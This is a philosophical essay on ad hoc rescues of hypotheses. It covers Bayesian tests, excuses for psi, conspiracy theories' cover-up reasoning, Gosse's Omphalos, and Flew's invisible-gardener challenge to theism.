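People who accept the same mathematics still disagree about what "ad hoc" means. Howson and Urbach use it neutrally, as Strevens does, and see nothing wrong with ad hoc hypotheses as such, which may be probable or improbable. Wilcox reserves the term for failures and offers a test for identifying them.

Take the odds on the main hypothesis h against its denial before the anomaly. After the anomaly, take the odds on h and a together against the denial of h. The rescue succeeds, in Wilcox's terms, if the second odds are at least as good as the first. By Bayes' rule, this happens exactly when

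P(e|not-h) ≤ P(e|h and a) × P(a|h).

A rescue that falls short is ad hoc, and the further it falls short, the more ad hoc it is. For the healer, the left side is 0.95 and the right side equals P(a|h), because a makes the null result certain. To pass, the rescue would therefore need a probability of at least 0.95 before the trial. The neighbour gives it 0.1, which is far too low. The community member gives it 0.9, which is slightly too low, so the rescue remains a little ad hoc even for someone steeped in the theory of subtle energy.

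Wilcox's test can approve an improbable rescue if the alternatives are worse. Before anyone had studied the motion of Uranus, the probability that a planet of the right mass would be where Le Verrier put Neptune was tiny. The test compares this with the probability that Uranus would move just as it did if Newton's theory was false, which was also tiny if nobody had a rival theory that implied that motion.

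On Wilcox's test, whether a rescue is ad hoc depends on how well the denial of the main hypothesis predicts the evidence. Oddly, the healer's excuse would therefore pass even at 0.1 if healers without any power hardly ever got a null result. Schindler, who judges ad hocness by whether accepted theories give a good reason for the rescue, would presumably call the excuse just as arbitrary as before. Wilcox's test seems better for deciding whether a defender may go on believing as firmly as before than for explaining what people mean by "ad hoc".

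The choice between the two uses of "ad hoc" makes little practical difference. Howson and Urbach could call the neighbour's excuse ad hoc and improbable, and Wilcox could call it ad hoc because it is improbable, but they would all advise her to believe the same thing. On both views, fit with a worldview can help a rescue only by making it more probable before the anomaly.

### Resisting evidence by the rules

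In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) argues from Strevens's formula that people can hold on to a belief while updating correctly if they start out confident of it and expect some auxiliary hypothesis to account for any surprise. Their refusal to give up the belief, which psychologists often treat as a sign of bias, therefore needn't be one.

The formula assumes that the surprising observation was bound to happen if the main hypothesis is true and the old auxiliary is false. Most replacements for the old auxiliary would not imply the observation, but Gershman shows that the assumption roughly holds if people think that only a few auxiliaries are likely to matter and that causes produce their effects reliably, with little room for chance. After seeing the observation, they can discard every auxiliary that does not fit it. The remaining ones may look like excuses to an outsider.

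He cites evidence that people do think this way. In one experiment, Perfors and Navarro asked people to suggest rules that might pick out some of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. About 83% of the rules applied to no more than a fifth of the numbers. Prime numbers, a common suggestion, make up 16.8%. Laura Schulz and Jessica Sommerville showed four-year-olds something that produced its effect only some of the time. The children inferred that something was stopping it, rather than putting this down to chance. The healer's supporters reason the same way when his power works on Tuesday and fails on Wednesday in front of the doctors.

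Gershman treats "ad hoc" as just a label for hypotheses that have a low prior probability but make the evidence very likely. He concludes that people are "surprisingly rational", but adds that the same habits can lead to preposterous beliefs, and he does not claim to show that the Bayesian analysis is the right standard. He argues that a stubborn believer need not be reasoning badly from one step to the next, but this doesn't show that the person's starting beliefs were any good. Chance plays a large part in the disappearance of warts, so a strong preference for hidden causes over chance would itself be a mistake there.

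Bayesians sometimes reply that starting points matter less as evidence accumulates. According to some theorems, people who begin with very different probabilities will almost certainly come to agree on the truth. But the theorems that allow people to differ about likelihoods, as the neighbour and the community member do, require that for any two rival hypotheses, one implies some possible observation that the other rules out. A healing power that fails only in front of doctors could be defined to meet this condition, but one that fails whenever anybody might find out could not, so further trials need not bring its believers any closer to the doctors' view.

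## Belief systems that explain away their own failures

The healer's supporters had to come up with an excuse when the trial went badly, but people who hold certain other beliefs have much less to invent. Someone who thinks that magic works only if the ritual is perfect already has an explanation for the next failure, and someone who suspects a secret plot expects the plotters to hide the evidence. These excuses fit the defender's other beliefs about as closely as an excuse can. If fitting a worldview is enough to make a rescue respectable, they should be among the most respectable rescues.

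### Powers that fail under observation

Parapsychologists study alleged mental powers such as telepathy, which they call psi. When experiments fail to find psi, some parapsychologists attribute the failure to the nature of psi itself. *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day* (Boudry, 2013) collects their explanations. J. B. Rhine, one of the field's founders, remarked that precautions against cheating may hamper psychic performance. Others proposed that sceptical observers give off a negative kind of psi that cancels the ordinary kind. John Beloff wrote that psi is "actively evasive" and that psychics tend to lose their powers as testing continues, a pattern he called the decline effect. Some have suggested that the main function of psi is to create a sense of mystery, which would naturally make it hard to pin down.

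When critics objected that much of the evidence for psi came from badly run experiments, some parapsychologists replied that mistakes in method stimulate psi. Boudry points out that such proposals imply what one would expect if psi did not exist, because careless experiments would seem to find it and careful ones would not.

The decline effect also has an ordinary explanation. Rhine tested people with packs of 25 cards that carried five different symbols, so someone guessing at random gets about 5 right on average. If a thousand people guess at random, about 17 will get 10 or more right. If researchers pick these 17 as promising psychics and test them again, they will average about 5, and their powers will seem to have faded.

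### Excuses that people forget when things go well

Boudry calls a rescue ad hoc if it explains away an anomaly without yielding an independent prediction or otherwise improving the explanation. He is even more suspicious if nothing limits when defenders can use the excuse, or if they ignore it when they don't need it.

His simplest example is an astrologer who makes predictions from people's dates of birth. When a prediction fails, the astrologer says that the position of the stars at conception matters too. Few people know exactly when they were conceived, so this could excuse any failure. The astrologer also never mentioned conception while the predictions were coming true.

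Boudry finds the same pattern in Sigmund Freud. Freud's theory implied that neurotic patients had repressed certain childhood experiences. When a patient showed no sign of having had them, Freud argued that memories of ancient traumas, inherited from distant ancestors, could have the same effect. But he blamed another patient's neurosis on the boy's lack of a powerful father who could have threatened him with castration, a threat Freud thought necessary for healthy development. If people inherit memories of ancient traumas, as Freud claimed in the first case, the boy should not have needed a threat of his own.

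Using an excuse selectively can distort beliefs more than it may seem to. The member of the healer's community discussed earlier began with a probability of 0.2 that the healer could cure warts, and of 0.9 that his power, if real, fails when doctors watch. If the healer fails one trial and passes a second, the probability that he has the power should fall to about 0.02. A power that fails when watched would have failed again, so anyone who blamed the doctors for the failure should mostly attribute the success to luck. But someone who blames the doctors after the first trial and forgets about them after the second will end up at about 0.82.

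Boudry thinks a defender's motive can be a reason to suspect a rescue, though it does not make the rescue wrong. If someone likes the Big Bang theory because it suits their religion, and has no other good reason to believe it, that fit is the most likely explanation for their belief. On this view, a close fit with a worldview gives other people a reason to examine the evidence more carefully.

### Excuses built into a belief

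Boudry and his colleague Johan Braeckman distinguish two ways beliefs can become safe from criticism. An immunizing strategy is an argument that protects a belief system but does not belong to it. The healer's supporters would be using one if they said that science is only one way of knowing and cannot judge any other. People could use the same argument to defend almost anything, including rival healers. An epistemic defence mechanism is a feature of the belief system itself that has the same effect.

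The standard example of a defence mechanism comes from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's 1937 account of magic among the Azande of central Africa. When a ritual failed, believers still thought magic worked. They could blame the wrong material, a mistake in the ritual, or interference from another invisible force. Evans-Pritchard called these explanations secondary elaborations.

Such explanations can be reasonable. A baker whose loaf doesn't rise will probably blame the yeast before doubting that yeast makes bread rise, but the baker can test the yeast by stirring some into warm sugared water and seeing whether it froths. In the kind of magic that Boudry describes, people judge whether they performed the ritual properly partly by whether it worked. They therefore take a failure to show that something was wrong with the ritual, and no separate check could show that everything had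 been right.

Believers can also say that a ritual worked but that its effects are not yet visible or are purely spiritual. Sometimes two beliefs support each other in a circle. In one of Boudry's examples, people judge whether an amulet drives away evil spirits by whether the patient gets better, but they believe the patient had evil spirits partly because of the amulet's reputation. This kind of support does not count on Schindler's coherence account, because the beliefs that supply the reasons must have evidence of their own.

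In Boudry and Braeckman's account, blaming the ritual is often a sensible inference given what believers already think about magic, rather than scheming. Believers may not notice that they would have drawn the same inference after any failure.

### Whether elusive psi is an excuse

Adolf Grünbaum distinguished theories that cannot be refuted from theories whose defenders refuse to accept any refutation. He thought that Freud's theory was refutable and that the fault lay with the Freudians. Boudry doubts that the two problems are always so easy to separate. Many parapsychologists treat the elusiveness of psi as a central part of their theory, and he asks whom we should consult to find out whether it is one or only an excuse. He objects less to any single excuse than to the practice of making them without limit, which he thinks is part of parapsychology itself.

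Perhaps parapsychologists gain little whichever way they answer his question. If elusiveness is an excuse, it fails all of his tests. If it is part of the theory, a failed experiment is no longer an anomaly and needs no excuse, but successful experiments cannot support the theory either. A careful experiment that found psi would be evidence against the claim that psi eludes careful experimenters, and a careless one that found it would not surprise a sceptic. Parapsychologists who want to keep both the elusiveness and the experimental evidence would have to say how often and in what conditions psi is elusive, which researchers could then test.

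Boudry cites Leplin for the principle that a failure to detect something does less harm to a hypothesis if there are good independent reasons to expect the failure. Physicists believed in neutrinos before they could detect them, but their theory of how neutrinos interact implied that detection would be very difficult, and it also explained other facts about beta decay. Parapsychologists, by contrast, inferred that psi is evasive from their failure to find it.

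### Why a cover-up is harder to dismiss

Defenders of conspiracy theories often have such reasons. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley 1999) defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event by the secret actions of a fairly small group of people. Its main example is the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, in which Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building. Some people believe that federal firearms agents had been watching the bombers and planned to arrest them at the last moment. They think the agents lost track of the bombers, then blamed everything on McVeigh to hide their own part.

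Believers in this theory rely on what Keeley calls errant data, which the official account either leaves unexplained or seems to contradict. They cite early reports that the bureau had a warning, and they ask why a criminal mastermind would drive away in a car without number plates. Keeley answers that even the best theory should not explain all the data, because some will be false.

Believers can dismiss evidence against a conspiracy theory by saying that the conspirators planted it. Keeley denies that this is ad hoc. Scientists study things that do not resist being studied, whereas a conspiracy theorist investigates people who want the investigation to fail. He asks readers to imagine neutrinos that tried to avoid detection. Richard Nixon did obstruct the investigation of Watergate, the 1972 break-in at the Democratic Party's offices. Reporters who dropped their suspicions at the first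 contrary evidence would never have exposed him. Keeley concludes that it is reasonable to insist on falsifiability only when we have no reason to suspect powerful people of steering us away from the truth.

His argument seems right as far as it goes. A detective who finds no fingerprints in a burgled house does not conclude that there was no burglar, because burglars often wear gloves. We know this from other burglaries, just as we know from other scandals that officials sometimes hide their crimes. So the general idea of a cover-up has independent support, unlike the idea that psi is evasive.

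Alleging a cover-up doesn't necessarily explain away all contrary evidence. Keeley remarks that conspiracy theories are the only theories whose supporters treat evidence against them as evidence for them. Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, doubts that contrary evidence could support a theory. Guilty officials are likely to deny an accusation, but innocent officials deny accusations too. A denial is therefore neutral at best for the conspiracy theory, and if guilty officials sometimes confess, it is slight evidence of innocence.

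### Conspiracies that have to grow

Keeley objects to the amount of distrust that some conspiracy theories come to require. Believers in the Oklahoma City theory at first accused a few agents and their superiors. The FBI then investigated and reported no such plot, so they had to accuse the FBI too. They also had to suppose that reporters who should have come across the truth were hiding it. Most of what people know about the world comes from institutions like these, so a person who distrusts enough of them has little reason left to believe anything. Keeley quotes the writer Robert Anton Wilson, who argues that a conspiracy able to fake six million deaths could deceive us about anything, so Holocaust deniers have no better reason to believe that the Second World War happened than that the Holocaust did.

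Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, tries to explain why a conspiracy theory's circle of suspects has to widen. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's observation that an event usually leaves many separate traces, any few of which are enough to show that it happened. Carol Cleland used this to explain why a perfect murder is so difficult, because the murderer has to remove the footprints, fingerprints and flakes of skin one by one. A plot that many people plan over months leaves far more traces than one murder.

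The attacks of 11 September 2001 are Boudry's main case. Al-Qaeda tried to hide its preparations, yet the CIA and the FBI together had enough information to work out the plan beforehand. They failed largely because they were rivals and did not share it. By the evening of the attacks, the director of the CIA could tell the president who was responsible. Some people believe instead that the American government brought down the Twin Towers with explosives. That would have taken weeks of preparation and the help of dozens or hundreds of people. Nobody has found documents or phone records of such a plan, and none of the supposed helpers has confessed.

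A lack of evidence counts more against a conspiracy theory as time passes. Soon after an event, people may not have looked yet, so Boudry thinks it can be reasonable to suspect a conspiracy without proof, as it was with Watergate. Later, a believer must either accept that the evidence would have turned up by now or say that the investigators are hiding it. The second answer makes the conspiracy bigger, so it should have left more traces for other people to find, and the believer must then say that those people are hiding them too.

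Suppose, for example, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a conspiracy took place. If the conspirators were ordinary people, there is a 10% chance each year that somebody exposes them. But this person also thinks that the conspirators, if they exist, have a 10% chance of controlling the investigators and the press so completely that nobody ever will. The table shows what the person should think if no exposure comes.

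| Years without exposure | Probability that there was a conspiracy | Probability that the conspirators control everything, if there was one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

Anyone who still believes in the conspiracy after thirty years of silence should think it is probably enormously powerful. Believers often reach this conclusion, but the silence should also have made them doubt that there was a conspiracy at all. Estimates of its power rise only because a weaker conspiracy would probably have been exposed by now.

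The 10% is an invented figure, and it would vary from place to place. Boudry notes that silence is weaker evidence against a conspiracy in a dictatorship, where the government can intimidate witnesses and close newspapers, than in a country where a whistleblower may become rich or famous. It would also be weaker evidence against a small plot. A theory that the Mafia ordered President Kennedy's murder needs only a few conspirators at first, although it needs more to explain why the official inquiry blamed Lee Harvey Oswald alone.

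According to Napolitano, Steve Clarke made a related argument in 2002, that conspiracy theories often resemble Lakatos's degenerating research programmes. Keith Harris objected that neither Clarke nor Lakatos says exactly when a theory counts as degenerating. Boudry's argument gives a partial answer, since a theory about a large plot in an open society would count as degenerating sooner than one about a small plot in a closed society.

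### Conspirators who never make mistakes

In 2022 Boudry agreed with Keeley that the cover-up excuse isn't ad hoc, because it follows naturally from the theory it protects. He thinks this makes matters worse. He calls conspiracy theories epistemic black holes because, once believers credit the conspirators with enough cunning, no possible evidence can change their minds.

This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2013. By his earlier tests, a cover-up that can explain any evidence and yields no prediction of its own is ad hoc, even if it is central to the theory. He applied those tests to parapsychologists who regarded elusiveness as central to their theory. In his later paper, he calls a move ad hoc if it has no independent theoretical justification and serves only to rescue the theory, and he concludes that the cover-up is not ad hoc. But an excuse that a theory supplies for itself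 is hardly an independent justification. It would be more consistent to say that the general expectation of a cover-up is not ad hoc, but that each extension of it to the FBI, the press and so on is ad hoc unless there is some evidence for it.

Boudry considers that a believer might object that we know only about the conspiracies that failed, so we can infer little about how many succeeded. Popper thought that conspiracies hardly ever turn out as planned, but he could have been looking at a biased sample. Lee Basham, a philosopher who defends conspiracy theories, sees this as a reason to take them seriously. A determined believer can go further and say that the powerful occasionally let us discover a scandal such as Watergate to make us think that conspiracies are always exposed.

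Nobody can count undiscovered conspiracies, but Boudry replies that the same reasoning works equally well for any invented conspiracy. In his recipe, a theorist calls the official account of any event a cover story, looks for the kind of details that every account leaves unexplained, and chooses a culprit from among those who benefited. The theorist then treats the lack of evidence as a sign of the culprit's skill and calls critics dupes or accomplices. This works even on real conspiracies. There is a theory, for example, that Nixon was innocent and that his enemies staged the Watergate affair to get rid of him. One could blame several culprits for the same event, and the excuse that the culprit hid the evidence would protect each theory equally well.

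### Beliefs that no evidence can change

Napolitano instead uses "conspiracy theory" for a way of holding a belief. A belief in a conspiracy is a conspiracy theory if it is self-insulated, meaning that the believer takes the conspiracy itself as a reason to dismiss any contrary evidence they might normally come across. In symbols, P(C|E) = P(C) for every such piece of evidence E, where C is the claim that the conspiracy exists. She gives the example of someone who thinks that drug companies are hiding the fact that acupuncture cures most diseases. If this person would begin to doubt it if acupuncture failed to cure their flu, the belief is not a conspiracy theory in her sense.

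Napolitano then asks whether a self-insulated belief could ever be rational. Evidence makes no difference to people who are already certain, but nobody can reasonably be certain that a secret plot exists. Evidence also makes no difference if it is equally probable whether or not the plot exists, which can happen if the theory is vague enough. For example, "Somebody arranged the attacks of 11 September and is hiding the truth" is compatible with anything an investigator might find, like the claim that poisons leave the body when they are ready. She thinks that people who believe such a vague theory are really only doubting the official account.

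The theory becomes more informative if it says that officials had an explosive called nano-thermite planted in the steel beams, but then there is evidence against it. Investigators did not find enough explosive residue, and cutting the beams would have taken an enormous amount of thermite, which someone would have had to bring in unnoticed. Believers can change the details every time such evidence appears, but Napolitano calls these changes ad hoc and irrational. So a conspiracy theorist cannot reasonably hold a definite theory and also protect it from all contrary evidence.

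Her definition should apply only to people whose confidence stays high enough to count as belief. She would also count a belief as self-insulated if evidence could lower the person's confidence only to a certain level. That would include the person in the table above, whose confidence would never fall below about 0.09 because silence is no evidence against conspirators who control everything. But this person has almost given up the theory and is reasoning perfectly well.

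### Judging theories one at a time

Particularists are philosophers who hold that we must judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. They can reply that what Napolitano and Boudry describe happens with every theory, and that the question is whether a rescue lowers the theory's prior probability too much. The answer depends on the particular theory and cover-up.

Sometimes there is independent evidence of a cover-up. James Humes, the doctor who led President Kennedy's autopsy, burned some of his early notes, and in the 1990s the chemist Frederic Whitehurst exposed biased forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. These facts don't show that anyone conspired to kill Kennedy, but they make it a little less far-fetched to doubt an official finding. A cover-up may also need fewer conspirators than skeptics assume, because many employees will defend their institution in good faith, or avoid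 asking questions that could damage it, without knowing they are protecting anyone.

Particularists can also answer Boudry's point that many incompatible theories fit the same evidence. Theories that fit the evidence equally well may still differ greatly in how probable they were beforehand. It was always more likely that the White House hid its part in the Watergate break-in than that its enemies staged the whole affair, and adjusting the second theory to fit the evidence does not make it as good as the first.

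This reply is right that a theory isn't discredited merely because its defenders could blame a cover-up. But it doesn't defeat Boudry's argument from traces, since particularists also have to ask how many people a plot would need and how long it has stayed secret. Boudry calls his view moderate and allows for attention to particulars. The two sides still disagree about how suspicious to be before examining a theory, and that depends largely on which theories they have in mind. Particularists tend to think of claims that a drug company hid its data, while their opponents tend to think of claims that the Moon landings never happened.

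Others have looked for a middle position. Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them. *Genuine Generalism* (2025) proposes defining conspiracy theories so that testimony from people better placed to know undermines all of them. The second proposal gives a clear reason for general suspicion, but it will not persuade a believer whose theory implies that those people are lying. The doctor and the healer's community faced the same problem of deciding whose beliefs should count as the background.

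### A general distrust of institutions

Many conspiracy theories rest on a worldview in which the authorities habitually deceive the public. Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, use Strevens's analysis to ask when it is rational to rely on such a belief. They consider someone who thinks that Princess Diana is still alive and then sees photographs of her funeral. If the media are trustworthy, the photographs are strong evidence against this belief. But if the person thinks it more likely that the government staged the funeral, they will mostly doubt the media instead. Such people may seem to ignore the evidence when they are responding to it by changing their beliefs about the media.

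A general distrust can support theories that contradict each other. In one study that Poth and Dolega discuss, people who thought American officials were hiding something about the raid on Osama bin Laden were more likely to agree both that he was already dead when the soldiers arrived and that he was still alive. Some critics doubt that the respondents really believed both. Either claim would explain why officials might lie, so a person could find both more plausible than the official account without being sure of either. But evidence that officials lied would not show which claim is true, so the distrust makes many cover-ups likely while doing little to support any particular one.

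Poth and Dolega compare Watergate with the false belief that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips in people. Suspicion of Nixon's denials led investigators to further evidence, including the tapes on which he discussed the cover-up. Believers in the microchip plot explain a photograph of Gates being vaccinated by saying he bribed a nurse to inject salt water. Poth and Dolega call this rescue desperate if the believer started with high trust in nurses.

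That may blame the wrong thing. Strevens's formula depends on how far someone would trust the nurse if the plot were real, and a man able to arrange a pandemic could presumably bribe a nurse. Suppose a doubter gives the plot a 1% chance and thinks that, if it is real, there is a 90% chance that Gates would fake his vaccination. By the formula, the photograph lowers the probability of the plot only from 1% to 0.9%, so the theory loses little by relying on a bribed nurse. The theory is incredible mainly because it was incredible before anyone saw the photograph, and a good excuse doesn't make it more credible.

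Poth and Dolega judge whether a conspiracy belief is reasonable by its record, not by a rule set in advance. They think it is rational to protect a belief with a good enough record of success, and that repeated rescues must eventually bring down a belief that keeps failing. This does happen to belief in ordinary conspirators, but belief in conspirators who control everything stops falling, so someone who starts out nearly certain that they exist can remain convinced.

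### Whether believers change their minds

How many people are so well protected is an empirical question. Napolitano relies partly on the common experience of arguing with a conspiracy theorist who has an answer to everything. This is weak evidence, since conspiracy theorists often find their opponents just as frustrating.

Some people who seem immune to evidence may not believe what they say. *Believing in Shmeliefs* (Levy, 2024) describes an experiment in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Trump's voters chose the photograph of his inauguration, although that crowd was plainly smaller. Levy thinks few of them were sincere and many were probably showing support for their side. He also thinks some people become so absorbed in a playful fantasy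 that they mistake it for a belief. Evidence against a claim will have little effect on people who never accepted it because of evidence.

In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether evidence can change conspiracy beliefs. Each of the 2,190 American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. They then had a three-round conversation with an AI system, GPT-4 Turbo. For some participants, the researchers had instructed the AI to answer that evidence and try to lower their belief. The others talked with it about something unrelated.

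The conversations with the AI lowered belief in the theories by about a fifth on average, so someone who had rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 would drop to about 64. The effect was as large two months later, and it occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The AI did not lower belief in conspiracies that had really happened, which suggests that participants were not simply agreeing with whatever it told them.

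These results make it hard to claim that belief in conspiracy theories is usually immune to evidence. Participants could have blamed a cover-up, but often they did not, or did not find that excuse good enough. Napolitano could reply that those who changed their minds never held conspiracy theories in her sense, but then her account would cover only some of the people who believe in faked Moon landings and secret world governments. However, an average fall in belief of a fifth still leaves many participants believing, and we cannot tell from an average how many of them would have dismissed any evidence at all.

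## Theism, created fossils and the problem of evil

Theists believe that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God created the world. They have had many centuries to work out what God would do and why, whereas people who blame a secret plot have to guess what the plotters would do. Theists therefore have an unusually rich stock of beliefs to draw on when an observation seems to count against them, and critics complain that this lets them explain away anything.

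### The tree-fern that was five minutes old

By the 1850s geologists had concluded that the Earth was immensely old, while a plain reading of the Bible suggested an age of a few thousand years. Philip Henry Gosse, an English naturalist and devout Christian, tried to reconcile the two in *Omphalos* (1857), whose title is the Greek word for navel. He compared the geologists to astronomers whose calculations were sound but who could not explain the motion of Uranus because they had not allowed for Neptune. He argued that the geologists had likewise not allowed for something about creation.

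Gosse argued that the life of every organism is part of a circle. A cow grows from an embryo, the embryo from an egg cell, and the egg cell comes from another cow. If God created the first cow, he must have started at some point in the circle. Since a cow at any stage bears the marks of earlier stages, the first cow would have borne the marks of stages that never happened. Gosse called such stages prochronic, because time played no part in them.

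He imagined a botanist examining a tree-fern that God has only just created. The botanist counts about 150 scars where old fronds dropped off, a dozen living fronds and as many withered ones. Since the plant grows about six fronds a year, the botanist concludes that it must be roughly thirty years old. The reasoning is faultless, but the fern is less than five minutes old. Supposing that God began with eggs would not help, because a hen's egg contains cords that were twisted as the yolk turned on its way down the hen's oviduct. And if God made the first man, whether as an adult or a baby, the man had a navel although he never had a mother.

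Gosse assumed that God created matter and that species do not change into one another. Given sudden creation, these beliefs entailed that the first plants and animals showed false signs of age, since he thought a tree-fern without scars would not be a tree-fern. To extend the argument to fossils, he needed the history of the whole Earth to be a circle, as he took the life of each organism to be, and he admitted that he couldn't prove it. He asked only whether God might have conceived the entire history of the world and made it real from some point partway through. His explanation therefore fitted his wider beliefs very closely for navels but much more loosely for fossils, the anomaly he had set out to remove.

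Critics could object that an extinct reptile is not part of any living animal in the way that rings are part of a tree. Gosse answered that a navel is also the record of a separate creature, the mother. This is ingenious, but anyone can observe the cycle of reproduction that produces navels, and nobody has observed a similar cycle that produces worlds.

Gosse denied that his view made God a deceiver. He argued that God gave the first trees rings because rings are part of being a tree, not to fool anybody. He also rejected the older suggestion that God could have made the fossils just as they are by an act of sheer power, for no reason anyone could give. The later claim that God planted fossils to test people's faith differs from Gosse's view because it gives God a purpose that Gosse thought unworthy of God. Many Christians did not see the difference. According to the memoir by Gosse's son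 Edmund, the clergyman and novelist Charles Kingsley could not believe that God had written on the rocks "one enormous and superfluous lie".

On Gosse's view the world looks exactly as it would if the geologists were right, so no fossil could count for or against his view. He told geologists to carry on as before, and to treat their vast ages as time in the mind of God. His principle also does not favour one date of creation over another. He described how the world would look if God had created it in 1857, complete with half-built houses and half-worn clothes in the wardrobes. He thought only a witness could tell us the date, and he took the Bible to be one. For someone who trusts the Bible less than Gosse did, his argument removes an objection to recent creation without giving any reason to believe in it.

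In *Omphalos, Miracles, and Occam's Razor*, Bennett defends Gosse against the usual charges that his theory cannot be refuted and is needlessly complicated, arguing that Gosse started from different assumptions about what needed explaining. On Bennett's account, Christians rejected the theory because it had no theological meaning, not because its logic was faulty. If so, part of the theory's problem was that it fit poorly with its own worldview. Gosse's readers believed in a God who created the world, but most of them also expected God not to mislead them through his works.

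### Does every new fossil support the excuse?

Schindler reports a 2005 argument by the philosopher Eric Barnes against the view that independent evidence stops a hypothesis from being ad hoc. Barnes used the cruder story about fossils, in which a creationist faced with awkward fossils says that they are God's playful writing in stone, perhaps meant to test our faith. Philosophers call this the "Gosse dodge", which is rather unfair to Gosse. If the creationist says this about all fossils, including those still in the ground, every fossil found later agrees with the hypothesis. None of those later fossils prompted the hypothesis, so each seems to be independent evidence for it, yet it looks as ad hoc as before.

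Schindler thinks one could object to the example in two ways. First, the hypothesis may be too vague to refute, in which case nobody should take it seriously as science. Second, a supporter of the independent-evidence account could reasonably ask for a different kind of evidence, since another fossil is much the same kind as the old ones. Schindler sympathises with both objections but still agrees with Barnes that independent support isn't enough.

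A simpler reply seems stronger to me. Geologists also expected more fossils, so finding a new one does not favour the creationist's account over theirs. Finding Neptune was different, because someone who doubted Newton's theory had little reason to expect a planet at that spot. Worrall similarly holds that if a creation story has been fitted to the fossils, they support it only for someone who already accepts creationism, and they do not support creationism itself.

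Wilcox assigns probabilities to a version of the created-fossils hypothesis from a joke by the comedian Bill Hicks, in which a man who believes the world is 12,000 years old says God put dinosaur fossils there to test our faith. Wilcox gives the fossils a probability of 0.5 if the scientific account of the Earth is right, and of 1 if the Earth is young and God is testing us. But he gives only a 0.01 probability that God would set such a test if the Earth is young. For the rescue to succeed by his standard, that probability would have to be at least 0.5.

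The creationist can object that 0.01 is the doubter's figure. But Wilcox suggests that creationists who had never heard of fossils might well have been confident that a loving God would not mislead people so badly. He also thinks people can criticise a starting probability by asking whether the method used to reach it has a good record.

### Geese with webbed feet

In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin argued against special creation, the belief that God created each species separately. Wilcox takes four of his examples:

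- Blind insects in American caves resemble the insects outside those caves more than they resemble blind insects in European caves.
- Some geese have webbed feet although they live on dry land and rarely go near water.
- Organs tend to resemble earlier, transitional ones, without sudden leaps.
- A human hand, a mole's paw, a porpoise's paddle and a bat's wing contain the same bones in the same order.

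Common descent makes all of this unsurprising. A believer in special creation can say of each fact that it pleased God to make things that way. Darwin complained that this was "only restating the fact in dignified language". Wilcox doubts that this is quite right, since a claim about geese is not the same as a claim about what God wants. He thinks the trouble is that each added hypothesis makes the whole account less probable. Suppose that, before we knew the facts, each of these wishes had an even chance of being God's, independently of the others. The probability of all four is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, and it halves again with every further fact of this kind. Wilcox gives the facts a probability of 0.2 if Darwin was right, so special creation does worse even though its added hypotheses make the facts certain.

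The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that God's wishes are unconnected. A creationist could say that God likes to vary a common plan, and that this one preference accounts for the bones, the geese and the absence of leaps. Special creation would then need two added hypotheses instead of four, with a joint probability of 0.25, and would be slightly ahead. Darwin's supporters could answer that a liking for common plans does not imply that geese on dry land will have webbed feet, and that giving each hypothesis an even chance was generous. Still, the creationist has improved the case in the right way, by finding one belief about God from which several facts follow.

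Darwin did not think his argument counted against religion in general, and he saw no good reason why his book should shock anyone's religious feelings. Suffering is a more direct threat to theism, because it seems to conflict with God's goodness or power.

### The invisible gardener

*Theology and Falsification*, a short 1950 paper by the English philosopher Antony Flew, begins with a story he adapted from John Wisdom. Two explorers find a jungle clearing where flowers and weeds grow. One believes that a gardener tends it. They keep watch but see nobody, so the believer says that the gardener must be invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol it with bloodhounds, but nobody cries out, the wire never moves and the dogs never bark. The believer now says that the gardener feels no shocks and has no smell. The other explorer asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or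 from no gardener at all.

Flew thought theists do the same. They say God loves us as a father loves his children. But when a child is dying of throat cancer, the child's father is frantic to help, while God shows no sign of concern. Theists then say God's love is not merely human, or that we can't understand it. Each qualification allows something the original claim seemed to rule out, and Flew thought the claim could die "the death by a thousand qualifications". He asked theists what would have to happen to convince them that God does not love us or does not exist.

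The Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare accepted that religious beliefs are not assertions that evidence could refute, but denied that this makes them unimportant. He described a student who is convinced that all the university's teachers want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the kindest ones they can find, and he says their kindness only shows how cunning they are. Hare called an outlook like this a blik. Other people have a sane blik about teachers, which greatly affects how they live, though on Hare's view no observation has established it. Flew replied that most believers do mean to assert something about the universe, and that Hare's defence gives this up. Flew seems right about most believers. Hare also leaves unclear how anyone could tell a sane blik from a mad one without looking at evidence.

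Basil Mitchell, another Oxford philosopher, answered that theists do let suffering count against God's love, but refuse to let it count decisively. In his story, a member of the resistance in an occupied country spends a night talking with a stranger, who says that he commands the resistance and asks for trust whatever happens. The man is deeply impressed. Later he sometimes sees the stranger helping the resistance, and sometimes in police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy. He goes on believing that the stranger is on his side, though he feels how much the arrests count against this. His friends ask how long he can keep it up before it becomes silly. Mitchell thought that nobody could say in advance, and that it depends on the impression the stranger made at the start.

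Unlike Flew's explorer, Mitchell's believer has evidence about the stranger from before the arrests. Flew accepted much of this but replied that God differs from the stranger. A resistance leader may have to hand over a few people to protect the rest because his powers are limited, whereas an all-powerful God always has other means. This is a good objection to Mitchell's comparison, and it shows that theists need a reason why even an all-powerful being would allow suffering.

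### Possible reasons and likely ones

Theists have offered many responses to the problem of evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil* distinguishes defences from theodicies. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga used "theodicy" for an account of God's actual reason for permitting evil, and "defence" for an account of what that reason might be.

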